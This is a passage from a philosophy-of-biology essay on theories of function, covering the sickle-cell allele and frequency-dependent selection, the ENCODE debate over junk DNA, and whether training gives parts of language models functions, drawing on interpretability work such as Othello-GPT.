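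An evolved lion and a lion that appeared by chance this morning could have hearts with exactly the same propensities. The evolved lion has a heart because ancestral hearts pumped blood, while the other has one by accident. The hearts' present powers cannot explain this difference, because they are identical. The organisational theory can explain why both hearts are still there this evening, but not how either lion came to have one. Dong and Piccinini accept a second, stronger notion of function for traits that exist because of selection, and on that notion, too, only the evolved lion's heart has a function.

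## The sickle-cell gene: a trait whose advantage depends on how common it is

Selection has favoured the sickle-cell allele, a version of a gene, in parts of Africa for thousands of years. Yet most people there don't have it, whereas every healthy lion has a heart and every bird has feathers. One copy of the allele protects its bearer against malaria, but two copies cause a severe disease.

The gene carries the instructions for part of haemoglobin, and everyone inherits one copy from each parent. The sickle-cell allele differs from the usual version by a single letter of DNA. The haemoglobin molecules it produces can stick together in long fibres when they give up their oxygen. In people with two copies of the allele, these fibres bend red blood cells into stiff crescents, which block small blood vessels and break down early. The results include anaemia, attacks of severe pain, strokes and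 organ damage. Carriers, who have one copy, make both kinds of haemoglobin and are usually healthy. They can catch malaria but are about 90 percent less likely than others to become severely ill with it.

The Global Burden of Disease study estimated that about 515,000 babies were born with sickle-cell disease in 2021, more than three-quarters of them in sub-Saharan Africa, and that 7.7 million people were living with it. These figures include people who have one sickle-cell allele and a different faulty allele. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children. In some parts of tropical Africa, at least 15 percent of copies of the gene are the sickle-cell allele.

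### An allele that stops at 13 percent

A simple model shows how the allele can spread and then stop spreading. Suppose that, in a region with malaria, people with no copies leave 85 percent as many children as carriers do, and people with two copies leave none. The fitnesses of people with zero, one and two copies are then 0.85, 1 and 0. These numbers are illustrative, and the fitness of 0 is too low wherever patients get good treatment.

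Let q be the frequency of the sickle-cell allele, and suppose that people choose partners without regard to it. A sickle-cell allele in a newborn is paired with a usual allele with probability 1 − q, which makes the child a carrier, and with another sickle-cell allele with probability q. Its average fitness is therefore

(1 − q) × 1 + q × 0 = 1 − q.

By the same reasoning, the average fitness of the usual allele is

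(1 − q) × 0.85 + q × 1 = 0.85 + 0.15q.

| Frequency of the sickle-cell allele | Its average fitness | Average fitness of the usual allele | Its frequency one generation later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.2% |
| 13% | 0.87 | 0.87 | 13% |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.90 | 25% |

The two averages are equal when q = 0.15/1.15, or about 13 percent. At that point, about 76 percent of babies have no copies, 23 percent have one and 1.7 percent have two. The allele no longer has an advantage over the alternative, and average fitness in the population has risen only from 0.85 to 0.87.

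Selection is frequency-dependent when the fitness of a type depends on how common it is. In this model, the allele's fitness depends on its frequency because, as it spreads, more of its copies end up in children who have two. Each person's fitness depends only on their own genotype, so a carrier's fitness is 1 however many other carriers there are.

Biologists speak of the allele as having a function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Jared Diamond, who wrote in 1994 of "the protective function of the sickle-cell gene". On the selected-effects theory, protection is the allele's function because selection favoured the allele for it. Protection is also its function in carriers in malarial regions on the propensity and goal-contribution theories, though a propensity theorist has to consider carriers separately, because the allele's average advantage is zero at a frequency of 13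 percent. On the causal-role theory, the allele has one role in an analysis of resistance to malaria and another in an analysis of how red cells block blood vessels.

### What the function leaves out

Christie, Brusse and colleagues (2022), in *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions?*, do not mostly dispute which functions the selected-effects theory assigns. They argue that these functions often fail to explain why traits exist, which is supposed to be the theory's great advantage. They condense earlier definitions, including Millikan's and Neander's, into four conditions. Roughly, a trait has an effect as its function if:

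1. ancestral populations varied in the trait;
2. individuals with the trait were more likely to produce the effect;
3. producing it caused some of them to leave more offspring than they would have left with a rival trait; and
4. selection for the trait on this account influenced how common it is now.

Christie and colleagues do not discuss the sickle-cell allele, but it meets all four conditions. They object that such conditions pick out only the occasions on which a trait did better than its rivals. Someone who knew only that the allele protects against malaria would expect it to have spread to everyone. To explain why it stopped at 13 percent, we also have to mention the children who die because they have two copies, and those deaths are not part of the allele's function.

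Their main real example is the Gouldian finch of northern Australia. Red-headed birds have more testosterone and usually win nest holes from black-headed birds, which put more effort into raising their young. When red-heads are common, however, they waste time and energy fighting each other. Biologists model this as a contest between "hawks", which fight, and "doves", which back down. Suppose the prize has value V and losing a fight does a greater amount of harm, C. A hawk takes the whole prize from a dove, and two doves share it. The two types do equally well when hawks make up V/C of the population, so if the harm is four times the value of the nest, a quarter of the birds will be hawks. That is roughly the proportion of red-heads in the wild, although the biologists who studied the finches used a more complicated model.

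Winning nest holes is the selected function of the red-heads' extra testosterone, but this does not explain why only a quarter of the birds have it. Christie and colleagues doubt that it explains why red-heads exist at all, because a population of only red-heads collapses in some versions of the model. The function also seems to depend on how the population reached its present balance. If black-heads invaded a population of only red-heads, the red-heads did worse than the black-heads throughout the red-heads' decline, so they never met the third condition.

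Christie and colleagues also imagine, without claiming it happened, a changing environment in which biting flies evolve to prefer whichever pattern is most common among their hosts. Stripes would then protect zebras only while striped animals were rare. If zebras were the flies' only hosts, stripes might attract extra bites about half the time.

Another of their examples is a plant whose seeds germinate in different years, so that one drought cannot kill all its seedlings. Such hedging can succeed even if it lowers average output. Suppose a gambler's reproductive output is 1 in good years and 0.5 in bad ones, while a hedger's is always 0.71. The gambler has the higher average, 0.75, but output multiplies over generations. After one good year and one bad year, the gambler's line has changed by a factor of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the hedger's by 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.504. To explain the hedger's success,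 we have to consider the good and bad years together.

The sickle-cell allele most resembles the finches, since it spreads when rare, declines when common and settles at a stable frequency. But red-headed finches suffer from competition with other red-heads, whereas carriers are no worse off for living among carriers. The allele's disadvantage arises from the way children inherit genes. The model also treats malaria as fixed, but real parasites may be adapting. In 2022 Gavin Band and colleagues reported that, among severely ill children in the Gambia and Kenya, certain parasite variants were much more common in those with the sickle-cell allele. If these variants help parasites overcome the allele's protection, the case also resembles the imagined flies in some respects.

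Christie and colleagues think that selected-effects theorists face an unattractive choice. They can restrict the theory to traits with simple histories, which would exclude a great many traits, or they can claim only that a function has some relevance to why a trait exists. In the second case, Christie and colleagues argue, the organisational theory does just as well, and heart sounds acquire a function because stethoscopes have saved lives. The point about heart sounds seems wrong, since thumping hearts have never competed with silent ones.

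### Part of the explanation

The article drew eight commentaries, as Matthewson and Lean report in *Function, explanation, and other biological concerns*. In one of them, *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, Okasha (2022) replies that a function is always only part of an explanation. Even when a trait spreads to the whole population, a full account has to mention its genetic basis and the available alternatives. Okasha adds that the theory has to let us work out a trait's function from its history, but it need not let us do the reverse. If red-headed finches had driven out the black-heads, their testosterone would have had the same function but a different history, and its function would be no less objective.

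Okasha also argues that the theory extends easily to frequency-dependent selection when the population reaches a stable equilibrium. Each individual's trait is then a "best response", meaning that no available alternative would give that individual higher fitness, given the rest of the population. Once the finches reach equilibrium, winning nest holes keeps red-heads in the population, whether their share rose or fell to a quarter. Buller's weak theory requires only that a hereditary trait contributed to ancestors' fitness, so the red-heads' trait also has a function under that theory while they are declining.

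This defence is harder to apply to the sickle-cell allele. At a frequency of 13 percent, the two alleles do equally well on average, but carriers, who have one copy of the sickle-cell allele, do better than people with none or two. Selection cannot produce a population made up entirely of carriers, because on average only half the children of two carriers are carriers. Okasha lists the absence of genetic constraints among the conditions under which selection leads to adaptation, and inheritance imposes such a constraint here. If the allele has a function, as it seems to, then a trait can have a function even when most of the population is less well adapted than it could be.

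Garson's reply fits the case better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Garson thinks that Christie and colleagues have mistaken what functions are meant to explain. In the two-thousand-year-old debate about final causes, it is often right to cite a recent or partial contribution to fitness, even if the full story is more complicated. In a later paper, Garson says that a function helps explain why a trait's frequency is not zero. Among ruffs, a species of wading bird, about 1 percent of males look like females. Their unusual features have functions even though selection has never made those features common.

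In the model, if malaria disappeared, people with no copies of the sickle-cell allele would do as well as carriers, and the allele's frequency would halve in about eight generations. Protection against malaria therefore explains why the allele persists in malarial regions, while sickle-cell disease explains why it has not replaced the usual allele.

Dewey, in *Pressing Christie, Brusse, et al.'s Objection*, accepts that functions were never meant to explain a trait's frequency completely, but asks why we should single out the helpful effects when the harmful ones are just as necessary to explain how common the trait is. Both are needed to explain the allele's frequency, but only the protection explains its presence, because the allele would dwindle away without the protection and spread to everyone without the disease. If functions are supposed to explain why a trait is there, we therefore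 have a reason to count the protection and leave out the disease.

Okasha admits that the theory has more trouble with populations whose mix of traits never stabilizes. Male side-blotched lizards in California come in three forms. Orange-throated males are very aggressive and defend large territories. Yellow-throated males resemble females and sneak matings on those territories, so they do well against orange males. Blue-throated males defend smaller territories and beat the yellow males but lose to the orange ones. As in rock, paper, scissors, each form has an advantage over one of the others, so each becomes common and then rare in turn. Okasha thinks that the strategies have no functions, because at any time most of the lizards are using one that is not the best response to the current mix. On the selected-effects theory, they do have functions.

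The theory may be right about this. A yellow male gets past orange males because it looks like a female, and its line would probably have died out long ago if this did not work. It seems reasonable to call getting past orange males a function of the resemblance, even in years when yellow males are declining.

Signals matter more to philosophers who base mental representation on selected functions. Christie and colleagues think the theory does especially badly with signals, because senders and receivers adapt to one another. Okasha answers that many signalling systems still reach a stable equilibrium. In the simplest model, with two equally likely situations, two signals and two responses, senders and receivers with shared interests always end up communicating perfectly. More complicated models may never settle, but Okasha thinks the signals in most of those cases do not represent anything.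 Nicholas Shea also defends selected functions as a basis for representation, arguing that they pick out the outcomes that selection has systematically stabilised.

### How much credit development deserves

Christie and colleagues object that selection is more complicated than philosophers suppose. Rama (2025), in *Function and Selection Beyond Externalism*, argues against "explanatory externalism", the view that natural selection, acting on organisms from outside, is the only cause that adapts them to their surroundings. Rama argues that selected-effects theorists who accept this view cannot fully explain why traits exist or properly separate functions from lucky accidents. Rama draws on research into how development affects evolution but does not evaluate it, so the argument depends on how sound that research is.

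Part of the argument is that selection cannot preserve a trait unless each generation develops it again. Development can also adjust a trait to new conditions without selection. When the plant *Polygonum cespitosum* invaded North America, it quickly changed its form, physiology and reproduction in response to its new surroundings.

A selected-effects theorist can accept all this. The growth of red blood cells explains how each carrier comes to have sickle haemoglobin, but it does not explain why the allele is common in some regions and rare in others, because the cells grow in much the same way in places without malaria. Flexible development does require a small change to the theory. Young water fleas of some species grow protective "neck-teeth" when they detect chemicals from predators, and Okasha points out that a water flea might do so even if none of its direct ancestors ever did. The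 theorist can account for this by looking for the selected effect in the whole ancestral population.

Rama also objects that a trait may be neither selected nor an accident. Zebra stripes would be an example if they resulted from the way patterned skin develops and selection never favoured them. But the distinction between functions and lucky benefits applies to a trait's effects, not to the trait itself. Deterring flies would still be a lucky benefit if it played no part in explaining why zebras have stripes, however predictable the stripes were.

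Rama proposes replacing the principle that there is no function without selection with "no selection without function". On this view, a developing organism produces a useful trait, and the trait's function then causes its selection. Rama says the proposal still needs a good deal of work. The proposal is close to the propensity theory because it would give a useful new trait a function before selection had acted on it. A selected-effects theorist can answer, as with García-Valdecasas and Deacon's charge of regress, that selection requires only useful effects, not functions.

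Organisms also alter selection by changing their surroundings, which Rama counts as further evidence against externalism. Selection on the sickle-cell allele is a well-known example. In 1958 the anthropologist Frank Livingstone proposed that West African farmers had increased the allele's advantage by clearing forest, which created sunlit pools where malarial mosquitoes could breed. If Livingstone was right, people helped create the conditions in which selection favoured the allele, but selection still favoured it because it protected them against malaria.

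## The human genome: how much DNA is functional, and whether biology needs two concepts

The sickle-cell gene is one of about 20,000 human genes that carry instructions for proteins. The protein-coding parts of those genes make up little more than 1 percent of our DNA. Some of the rest also has well-established functions. *The Case for Junk DNA*, by Alexander Palazzo and Ryan Gregory, mentions the regions that control when genes are active, the DNA from which cells make useful RNA molecules, and the repeated sequences that give chromosomes their structure. But for decades many biologists thought that most of the genome did nothing for the organism. They called it junk DNA, a term the geneticist Susumu Ohno promoted in 1972.

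In 2012 the ENCODE project, a large collaboration to catalogue the working parts of the human genome, assigned biochemical functions to 80 percent of it. A news article in *Science* described the result as a eulogy for junk DNA. Evolutionary biologists objected that the project had confused what DNA does with what it is for.

### What ENCODE counted

*An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome* (2012), from the ENCODE (Encyclopedia of DNA Elements) project, defines a functional element as a stretch of DNA that encodes a product, such as a protein or an RNA molecule, or that "displays a reproducible biochemical signature". Examples of such signatures are a protein binding to the DNA and a particular structure in the chromatin, the material that DNA forms with the proteins that package it.

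The researchers gathered 1,640 data sets from 147 cell types. To find out which DNA the cells transcribe, or copy into RNA, they extracted and sequenced the cells' RNA. To find where transcription factors (proteins that help to switch genes on and off) attach to DNA, they used antibodies to pull out these proteins along with the DNA attached to them. They used the same technique to locate chemical marks on histones, the proteins around which DNA winds. Some of these marks usually accompany active genes, and others silent ones. To find open chromatin, where DNA is loosely packaged, they used an enzyme that cuts DNA most easily in those regions.

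A piece of DNA counted towards the total if any of these assays detected something there in any type of cell.

| What the assays detected | Share of the genome |
|---|---|
| At least one kind of element | 80.4% |
| RNA copied from the DNA | 62% |
| High levels of histone marks | 56.1% |
| Open chromatin | 15.2% |
| Transcription factors and other binding proteins | 8.1% |
| Strictest count: short sites where proteins seem to bind | 8.5% |

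The categories overlap, and the two largest contribute most to the total. Much of the transcribed DNA lies in introns, parts of genes that cells cut out of the RNA before using it. The strictest count is slightly larger than the count for binding proteins because it includes places where an unidentified protein shielded the DNA from the enzyme. The project's data support a figure of 8.5 percent or 80.4 percent, depending on which signatures count. ENCODE's researchers thought even the larger figure was too low, because they had not tested every type of cell.

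### How comparing species reveals selection

Mutations arise throughout the genome. If a mutation makes no difference to survival or reproduction, whether it spreads depends on chance alone. If it damages something useful, its carriers tend to leave fewer offspring and the mutation usually disappears, a process called purifying selection. So when two species descend from a common ancestor, their useful DNA should differ less than their useless DNA. Biologists describe DNA that has changed unusually slowly as constrained.

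Suppose humans and another mammal differ at 40 of every 100 letters in DNA where mutations have no effect, but at only 10 of every 100 in one particular stretch. Ignoring letters that changed more than once, selection seems to have removed

1 − 10/40 = 75 percent

of the changes that would otherwise have accumulated there. A low mutation rate could produce the same pattern, so biologists have to estimate that rate as well. Adding species helps, since a short stretch might match in two species by luck but is unlikely to match in two hundred.

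Doolittle and Brunet (2017), in *On causal roles and selected effects*, collect the main estimates of how much of the genome is constrained. Early comparisons with mice suggested about 5 percent. Gerton Lunter and colleagues lowered this to about 3 percent by studying where letters had been gained or lost, but a later version of their model gave 8.2 percent. The highest estimate, by Michael Pheasant and John Mattick, was 20 percent. Cooper, Rojas López and colleagues (2026), in *Genomic indicators of gene function*, take there to be about one constrained letter for every ten unconstrained ones, or roughly 9 percent, based on a comparison of 241 mammals.

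These estimates depend on knowing how fast useless DNA changes. Biologists often measure that rate in the remains of transposable elements, sequences that can insert copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome. About half of our DNA comes from them. *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, a 2013 reply to ENCODE's critics, objects that this method assumes transposable elements have no function. If selection had been preserving many of them, the baseline rate would be too slow, and other constrained DNA would look unconstrained. The objection is fair in principle, but biologists also measure the rate in letters within genes that can change without changing the protein. Doolittle and Brunet also quote the geneticist Chris Ponting's finding that insertions and deletions fall within transposable elements almost exactly where chance would put them.

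Constraint sets only a lower limit on how much DNA is functional. A spacer between two binding sites may need to be a certain length, whatever its sequence. Some DNA may also have become useful only recently. ENCODE's researchers found that, in DNA that only primates have, new variants were rarer in the regions they had marked as functional than elsewhere. This suggests that purifying selection has recently acted on some of those regions, though an average across thousands of them cannot show how many.

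In 2017 the biologist Dan Graur calculated that at most 25 percent of the genome could be functional, and probably much less. He based this limit on the number of children people would need to have. A baby has roughly 70 mutations that neither parent inherited, and more of these are harmful if more of the genome is functional. In the simplest model, each couple must have an average of 2eᵁ children to keep the population steady, where U is the number of new harmful mutations per child. The following examples assume that one in ten mutations in functional DNA is harmful. If 10 percent of the genome is functional, U is 0.7 and each couple needs about four children. If 80 percent is functional, U is 5.6 and they need about 540. The number falls if harmful mutations make one another worse, because each death then removes more of them, but it would have to fall very far to reach a realistic family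 size.

Ohno had a simpler argument, based on genome size. Some lungfish and salamanders have 36 times as much DNA as we do, though they are surely no more complicated. The Japanese pufferfish has an eighth as much DNA as we do and about as many protein-coding genes. Doolittle and Brunet imagine an ENCODE project on the lungfish. It would probably find biochemical activity in most of that genome too, and ENCODE's defenders would then have to explain why the lungfish needs so much more functional DNA than we do. If most lungfish DNA is junk despite its activity, then activity is weak evidence that most of ours is functional.

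### DNA that selection has never shaped

The most direct way to find out what activity shows about selection is to put DNA with no relevant history into a cell. The biologist Sean Eddy proposed doing this with millions of letters of random sequence. Camellato, Brosh and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic reversed sequences reveal default genomic states*, came closer to this than anyone had before in a mammal. They took the human gene *HPRT1* and the DNA around it, about 101,000 letters in all, and built the same sequence backwards. This destroyed the instructions for the protein but kept the proportions of letters and the pattern of repeats. They put both versions into yeast and mouse embryonic stem cells.

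Yeast transcribed both versions. Each contained about three times as many starting points for transcription as an equal length of yeast's own DNA. Beside eight of these starting points, the researchers inserted a gene for making histidine, a nutrient their yeast could not make. In all eight cases the yeast grew without a supply of histidine. Transcription that starts by accident can therefore be strong enough to express a useful gene.

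Mouse cells transcribed the normal human gene, but the researchers counted between zero and four RNA fragments from the reversed sequence. Gene-free stretches of mouse DNA of the same length typically produced 10 to 30. Camellato and colleagues conclude that DNA in these cells is inactive by default, and that transcription much higher than the background level may well be functional. This counts against the simplest criticism of ENCODE, that cells will transcribe anything. But the researchers point out that stem cells may transcribe unusually little DNA, and that the reversed sequence may have been too short to contain the right cluster of binding sites by chance.

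The silent sequence creates a different problem for ENCODE. At two places in the mouse genome, it acquired almost the same pattern of a histone mark that usually accompanies repressed genes and that ENCODE also mapped. A specific chromatin structure that recurs at both places looks very much like a "reproducible biochemical signature", so by the 2012 definition the reversed sequence seems to contain functional elements. Yet it had never been selected for anything, and it did nothing detectable for the mouse cell. The mark probably resulted from the many places where the letter C came just before G, since a version without these pairs lost the mark, though it stayed silent.

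A larger test uses plant DNA. According to the biology blog Sandwalk (2025), Brett Adey and Austen Ganley at the University of Auckland realised that a human cell line created in Japan, containing 35 million letters of plant DNA, could stand in for Eddy's random genome. Plant DNA isn't random, but it did not evolve to work in human cells. An abstract for the Lorne Genome Conference (2026) describes an experiment of this kind on human cells containing about 40 percent of the genome of thale cress, a small weed. The cells transcribed the plant DNA, but mostly from places unrelated to the plant's genes, which suggests that transcription began more or less at random.

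So human cells transcribe some DNA that was not selected to be transcribed in them, and transcription of a piece of human DNA does not show that it was selected to be transcribed. The amount of transcription is more informative. Cooper and colleagues compared known human genes with about ten times as many stretches of DNA from outside genes. They scored each measurement from 0, if it had the same distribution in both groups, to 1, if the distributions did not overlap. Transcription levels scored between 0.36 and 0.82, depending on the kind of gene and sample. Conservation between species scored as high as 0.84 for protein-coding genes, but only 0.12 to 0.24 for genes that produce long RNA molecules and no protein. Open chromatin and chemical marks on the DNA scored only 0.12 to 0.32. Biologists may have found the known genes partly because they are active and conserved, which would inflate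 the scores for both transcription and conservation. Still, data like ENCODE's can clearly help to identify functional DNA when researchers consider how strong a signal is, not only whether it is present.

### Activity, causal roles and selected effects

Doolittle and Brunet accuse ENCODE of two mistakes. The first is the fallacy of reasoning that, because functional genes are transcribed and have characteristic marks, everything with these features is functional. The second is confusing causal roles with selected effects. The claim that most DNA is junk means that natural selection did not favour it for what it does for the organism, and listing things that the DNA does cannot refute that. In *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function*, Graur and colleagues compare ENCODE's reasoning to saying, after a car hits a pedestrian, that the bonnet's function was to harm the pedestrian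 and the pedestrian's function was to dent the bonnet.

In the 2012 article, ENCODE's researchers were more careful than this suggests. They allowed that some of the elements are probably neutral, meaning that they may affect the cell without affecting fitness, so they did not claim that selection had favoured everything they counted. But they chose the word "functions" for the headline figure, and a reader who took it in the usual sense would have concluded that 80 percent of the genome was there because of what it does.

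Doolittle and Brunet suggest asking three questions about any piece of DNA:

1. Does it have a detectable effect, beyond simply being there?
2. Does this effect now help the organism to survive and reproduce?
3. Does past selection for that help explain why the DNA is there, or why it has the sequence it has?

ENCODE's assays test only whether there is an effect. A propensity or goal-contribution theorist also needs to know whether the effect helps the organism now, and a selected-effects theorist needs to know about the past as well. None of these theorists could derive a figure of 80 percent from the assays alone.

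Doolittle and Brunet seem too generous in thinking that ENCODE at least identified causal roles. The 2012 definition counted a piece of DNA as functional if something happened there, even if it contributed to no capacity of the cell. We could supply a capacity by analysing how a cell comes to contain so much RNA, and every transcribed letter would then contribute a little, but this would be no better than Cummins's analysis of circulatory noise.

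To establish a causal role, biologists usually delete a region of DNA or block its activity and see what the organism can no longer do (Davini 2022, *Function Pluralism in Biology*). ENCODE's researchers had such evidence for some regions. They used chromatin to predict which stretches were enhancers, which raise the activity of genes, and more than half of the predicted enhancers worked when tested experimentally. The enhancers that worked meet Cummins's standard. By 2020 the project had also changed its definition. *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes* requires biochemical activities to have "mechanistic roles in gene or genome regulation", which is close to what Cummins requires. The 80 percent figure does not meet this newer standard, because nobody has shown that most of the activity it includes regulates anything.

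The figure could also underestimate how much DNA has a causal role. A nucleus that contains more DNA tends to be larger, which affects the size of the cell. All DNA adds to the bulk of the nucleus, including the fifth of the genome in which ENCODE detected no biochemical activity. If selection has favoured a certain size of nucleus, adding bulk may even be a selected function of some DNA whose sequence does not matter. Doolittle and Brunet take this possibility seriously, but it would not support the usual claim that the DNA between genes is full of instructions.

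### Parasites and antidotes

The selected-effects theory does not give a single figure either. Transposable elements that copied themselves well became common, often without benefiting the organism. Garson counts this as a kind of selection that can create functions, so a transposable element that still works may have the function of copying itself. Godfrey-Smith and Buller would deny this, as they do for the segregation distorter, because the copying does not help the organism. Biologists who call transposable elements junk mean that they are useless to the organism.

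Most copies of transposable elements in our genome no longer work. If selection in the distant past were enough to give them a function, a large part of our genome would be parasitic DNA that counts as malfunctioning. Theories that require recent selection or continuing usefulness avoid this result, as they do with ostrich feathers. A few transposable elements have come to regulate nearby genes, and they have that function once selection preserves them for doing so.

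Doolittle and Brunet raise a harder case, which biologists call constructive neutral evolution. Suppose a gene's product happens to neutralise a poison that the body does not contain. Later, another gene mutates and begins to make that poison. The mutation does no harm, because the antidote is already there, so it can spread by chance. From then on, anyone who loses the antidote gene is poisoned, so purifying selection preserves it. Yet neutralising the poison played no part in the antidote gene's original spread, and deleting both genes would do no harm.

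Doolittle and Brunet say that selected-effects theories fail to deal with such cases, and they decline to classify the antidote's effect as either a selected effect or an exaptation. But Godfrey-Smith's modern-history theory does deal with them, since maintenance selection has been removing individuals who lack the antidote. Neutralising the poison is therefore the antidote gene's function, even though the organism would be no worse off if it had never had either gene. This fits the evidence from constraint, which shows what selection has preserved, whether or not selection caused it to spread in the first place.

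### One concept or two

ENCODE's defenders answered the charge of confusion by adopting function pluralism, the view that biology rightly uses more than one concept of function. According to Garson's *How to be a function pluralist*, Manolis Kellis and colleagues replied in 2014 that selected effects and causal roles both matter in molecular biology. The philosopher Pierre-Luc Germain and colleagues also defended a causal-role reading of the project's claims.

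Most philosophers of biology are now pluralists of some kind. In 1993 Godfrey-Smith argued that a version of the selected-effects theory explains much of the talk of functions in behavioural ecology, which studies how behaviour suits an animal's surroundings. He thought Cummins's account worked better in biochemistry, developmental biology and much of neuroscience, where biologists often ascribe functions without mentioning selection.

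According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Philip Kitcher and Paul Griffiths try to unite the two concepts by requiring every functional analysis to explain the fitness of the whole organism, meaning its capacity to survive and reproduce. A selected effect would then be a contribution to that capacity in the past, and a present function would be a contribution to it now.

This would exclude much of what ENCODE counted, since most of the activity has no known effect on fitness. But it would also exclude some of what makes the project useful. Huntington's disease results from a three-letter sequence that repeats too many times in one gene. Doctors want to know the causal role of the extra repeats in the disease, although the repeats do nothing for the patient's fitness. ENCODE also found that many of the variants that studies had linked to common diseases lie outside the protein-coding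 genes, in or near its elements. Researchers studying these variants need to know what the DNA does in the body, even if the disease begins too late to affect how many children people have. Even if function is defined by fitness, past and present effects can still differ. A transposable element that has just begun to regulate a useful gene contributes to fitness now, but that contribution does not explain why the element is there.

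One view, which Garson calls between-discipline pluralism, is that different branches of biology use different concepts of function. It is attractive because we could tell which concept a biologist meant from the biologist's field. Griffiths held in 2006 that anatomists, physiologists and molecular biologists investigate causal roles unless they turn to specifically evolutionary questions. Amundson and Lauder made a similar claim about anatomy, and James Maclaurin and Kim Sterelny made one about ecology. Ecologists ascribe functions to whole groups of organisms, such as the plants that feed everything else in a lake, and such groups do not usually compete and reproduce as units.

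Garson rejects it for two reasons. Biologists who don't mention selection may still rely on it, for example when they say that an organ is malfunctioning. And on his generalized theory, antibodies, synapses and learned behaviours can have selected functions too, so immunologists and neuroscientists may be talking about selected effects without being interested in evolution. Garson instead recommends within-discipline pluralism, the view that we should expect both concepts in every field. On his view, biologists mean selected effects when they use a function to explain why something is there or to say that it has failed, and causal roles otherwise. He thinks research on how animals avoid attack uses both concepts. Caro's work on why zebras have stripes is about selected effects, in his view, while a 2015 study by Kathleen Prudic and colleagues on how the eyespots on butterflies' wings protect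 them now is about causal roles.

The dispute over ENCODE supports him without relying on his broader notion of selection, which many philosophers doubt. Everyone was arguing about the same molecules, and ordinary natural selection is enough to distinguish the two concepts. ENCODE's researchers used both in a single article, defining functional elements by their activity and then using constraint to check whether they mattered. Griffiths could reply that a molecular biologist who asks whether DNA is junk has turned to an evolutionary question. That is true, but the view was attractive because we could infer the concept from a researcher's field, and we can no longer do that for someone who works on genomes.

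Pluralism about function does not justify the 80 percent figure, however. ENCODE's defenders may choose either concept, but evidence about causal roles cannot show that selection favoured the DNA. If they choose causal roles, they still need to say what most of the activity contributes to. Kellis and colleagues were right that molecular biology needs both concepts, which makes it more important for researchers to say which one they mean when they give a percentage.

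A philosopher who wants only one concept could reserve "function" for selected effects and call everything else a role or an activity. This would have prevented some of the confusion in 2012. But biologists would still need to study roles to understand Huntington's disease, and selection to explain why lungfish have so much DNA.

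## A language model: whether training gives its parts functions

Nobody recorded the selection that shaped the human genome, so biologists infer it from surviving DNA. But a language model's engineers know what text they used, what counted as an error and how errors changed the model. People can therefore agree on almost everything that happened in training and still disagree about whether training gave the model's parts functions.

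### How the training works

A language model is a program that predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model turns text into long lists of numbers, passes them through many layers of simple calculations, and produces a probability for every token that might come next. To write, it picks a probable token, adds it to the text and repeats. These probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, most of which start out random.

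In the first stage, pre-training, the model processes an enormous collection of existing text. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, use the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina* as an example. Given everything up to "unhappy in its own", the model should assign "way" a very high probability. The usual measure of error, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. If it gave "way" a probability of 10 percent, the loss is about 2.3, and if it gave 90 percent, the loss is about 0.1. Gradient descent then changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The backpropagation algorithm computes that direction for all the weights at once, which makes the method efficient even for very large networks (*The New Associationism*, 2026).

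A pre-trained model continues text but doesn't reliably do what people ask, so engineers fine-tune it. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière 2023) describes two common methods. In instruction tuning, the model learns from instructions paired with good responses. In preference tuning, people compare responses to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred kind more probable. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Engineers first use the comparisons to train a second model to predict people's ratings, then train the language model to produce responses with high predicted ratings.

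Many recent models also undergo reinforcement learning on mathematical, coding and other problems whose answers a program can check. The model produces several responses to each problem, the program marks them right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more probable. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular versions of this method each use gradient ascent to increase some quantity that rises with the probability of a correct answer.

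### What the parts contribute

Interpretability researchers study how a trained network produces its outputs. One of their best-known subjects is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It learned to predict mostly legal moves without being given the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then trained separate classifiers, called probes, to classify each square as black, white or blank from the model's internal activity. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the probes were wrong 1.7 percent of the time.

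A probe shows only that the information is present. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that networks can encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require. In this respect, a probe is like one of ENCODE's assays. To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to interfere with it. Neel Nanda and colleagues found patterns of activity in Othello-GPT that marked each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the current player's point of view. When they changed a square from "yours" to "mine", the model's predictions changed to match the altered board. Tracking the board therefore helps explain how the model predicts legal moves, which is what Cummins requires of a function.

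Researchers have since done similar experiments on commercial models. In 2025 a team at Anthropic studied how one of its Claude models completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model normally answered "Austin". When the team found a group of internal features associated with Texas and replaced their activity with activity associated with California, the model answered "Sacramento". In an analysis of how the model answers such questions, the function of the Texas features is to carry forward which state the question is about.

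Interventions can mislead, however. Hu and colleagues report that when researchers disable some of a network's attention heads, the parts that pass information between tokens, later parts can partly make up for the loss. A part may therefore have a role even if removing it changes little, just as the left kidney has a function even though the right one can compensate for its loss. If removing a part does change the output, the result may still fit several explanations of what the part was doing.

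There may also be no single correct way to divide a network into parts. The number of features that one popular method finds depends on the experimenter's choices. Many researchers take this as a sign that they have not yet found the true features. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question that assumption and argue that different divisions may suit different purposes, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception. This is compatible with Cummins's theory, in which a part has a function only relative to an analysis.

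So under the causal-role theory, parts of language models easily count as having functions, no matter how the models got their weights. History matters only in theories that use functions to explain why a part is there.

### Programs that compete

Some AI systems clearly use selection to produce things. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches for better computer programs. A user supplies a program and an automatic test that scores it. Language models propose changes, the test scores each altered program, and a database keeps promising ones as starting points for further changes. One search found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969.

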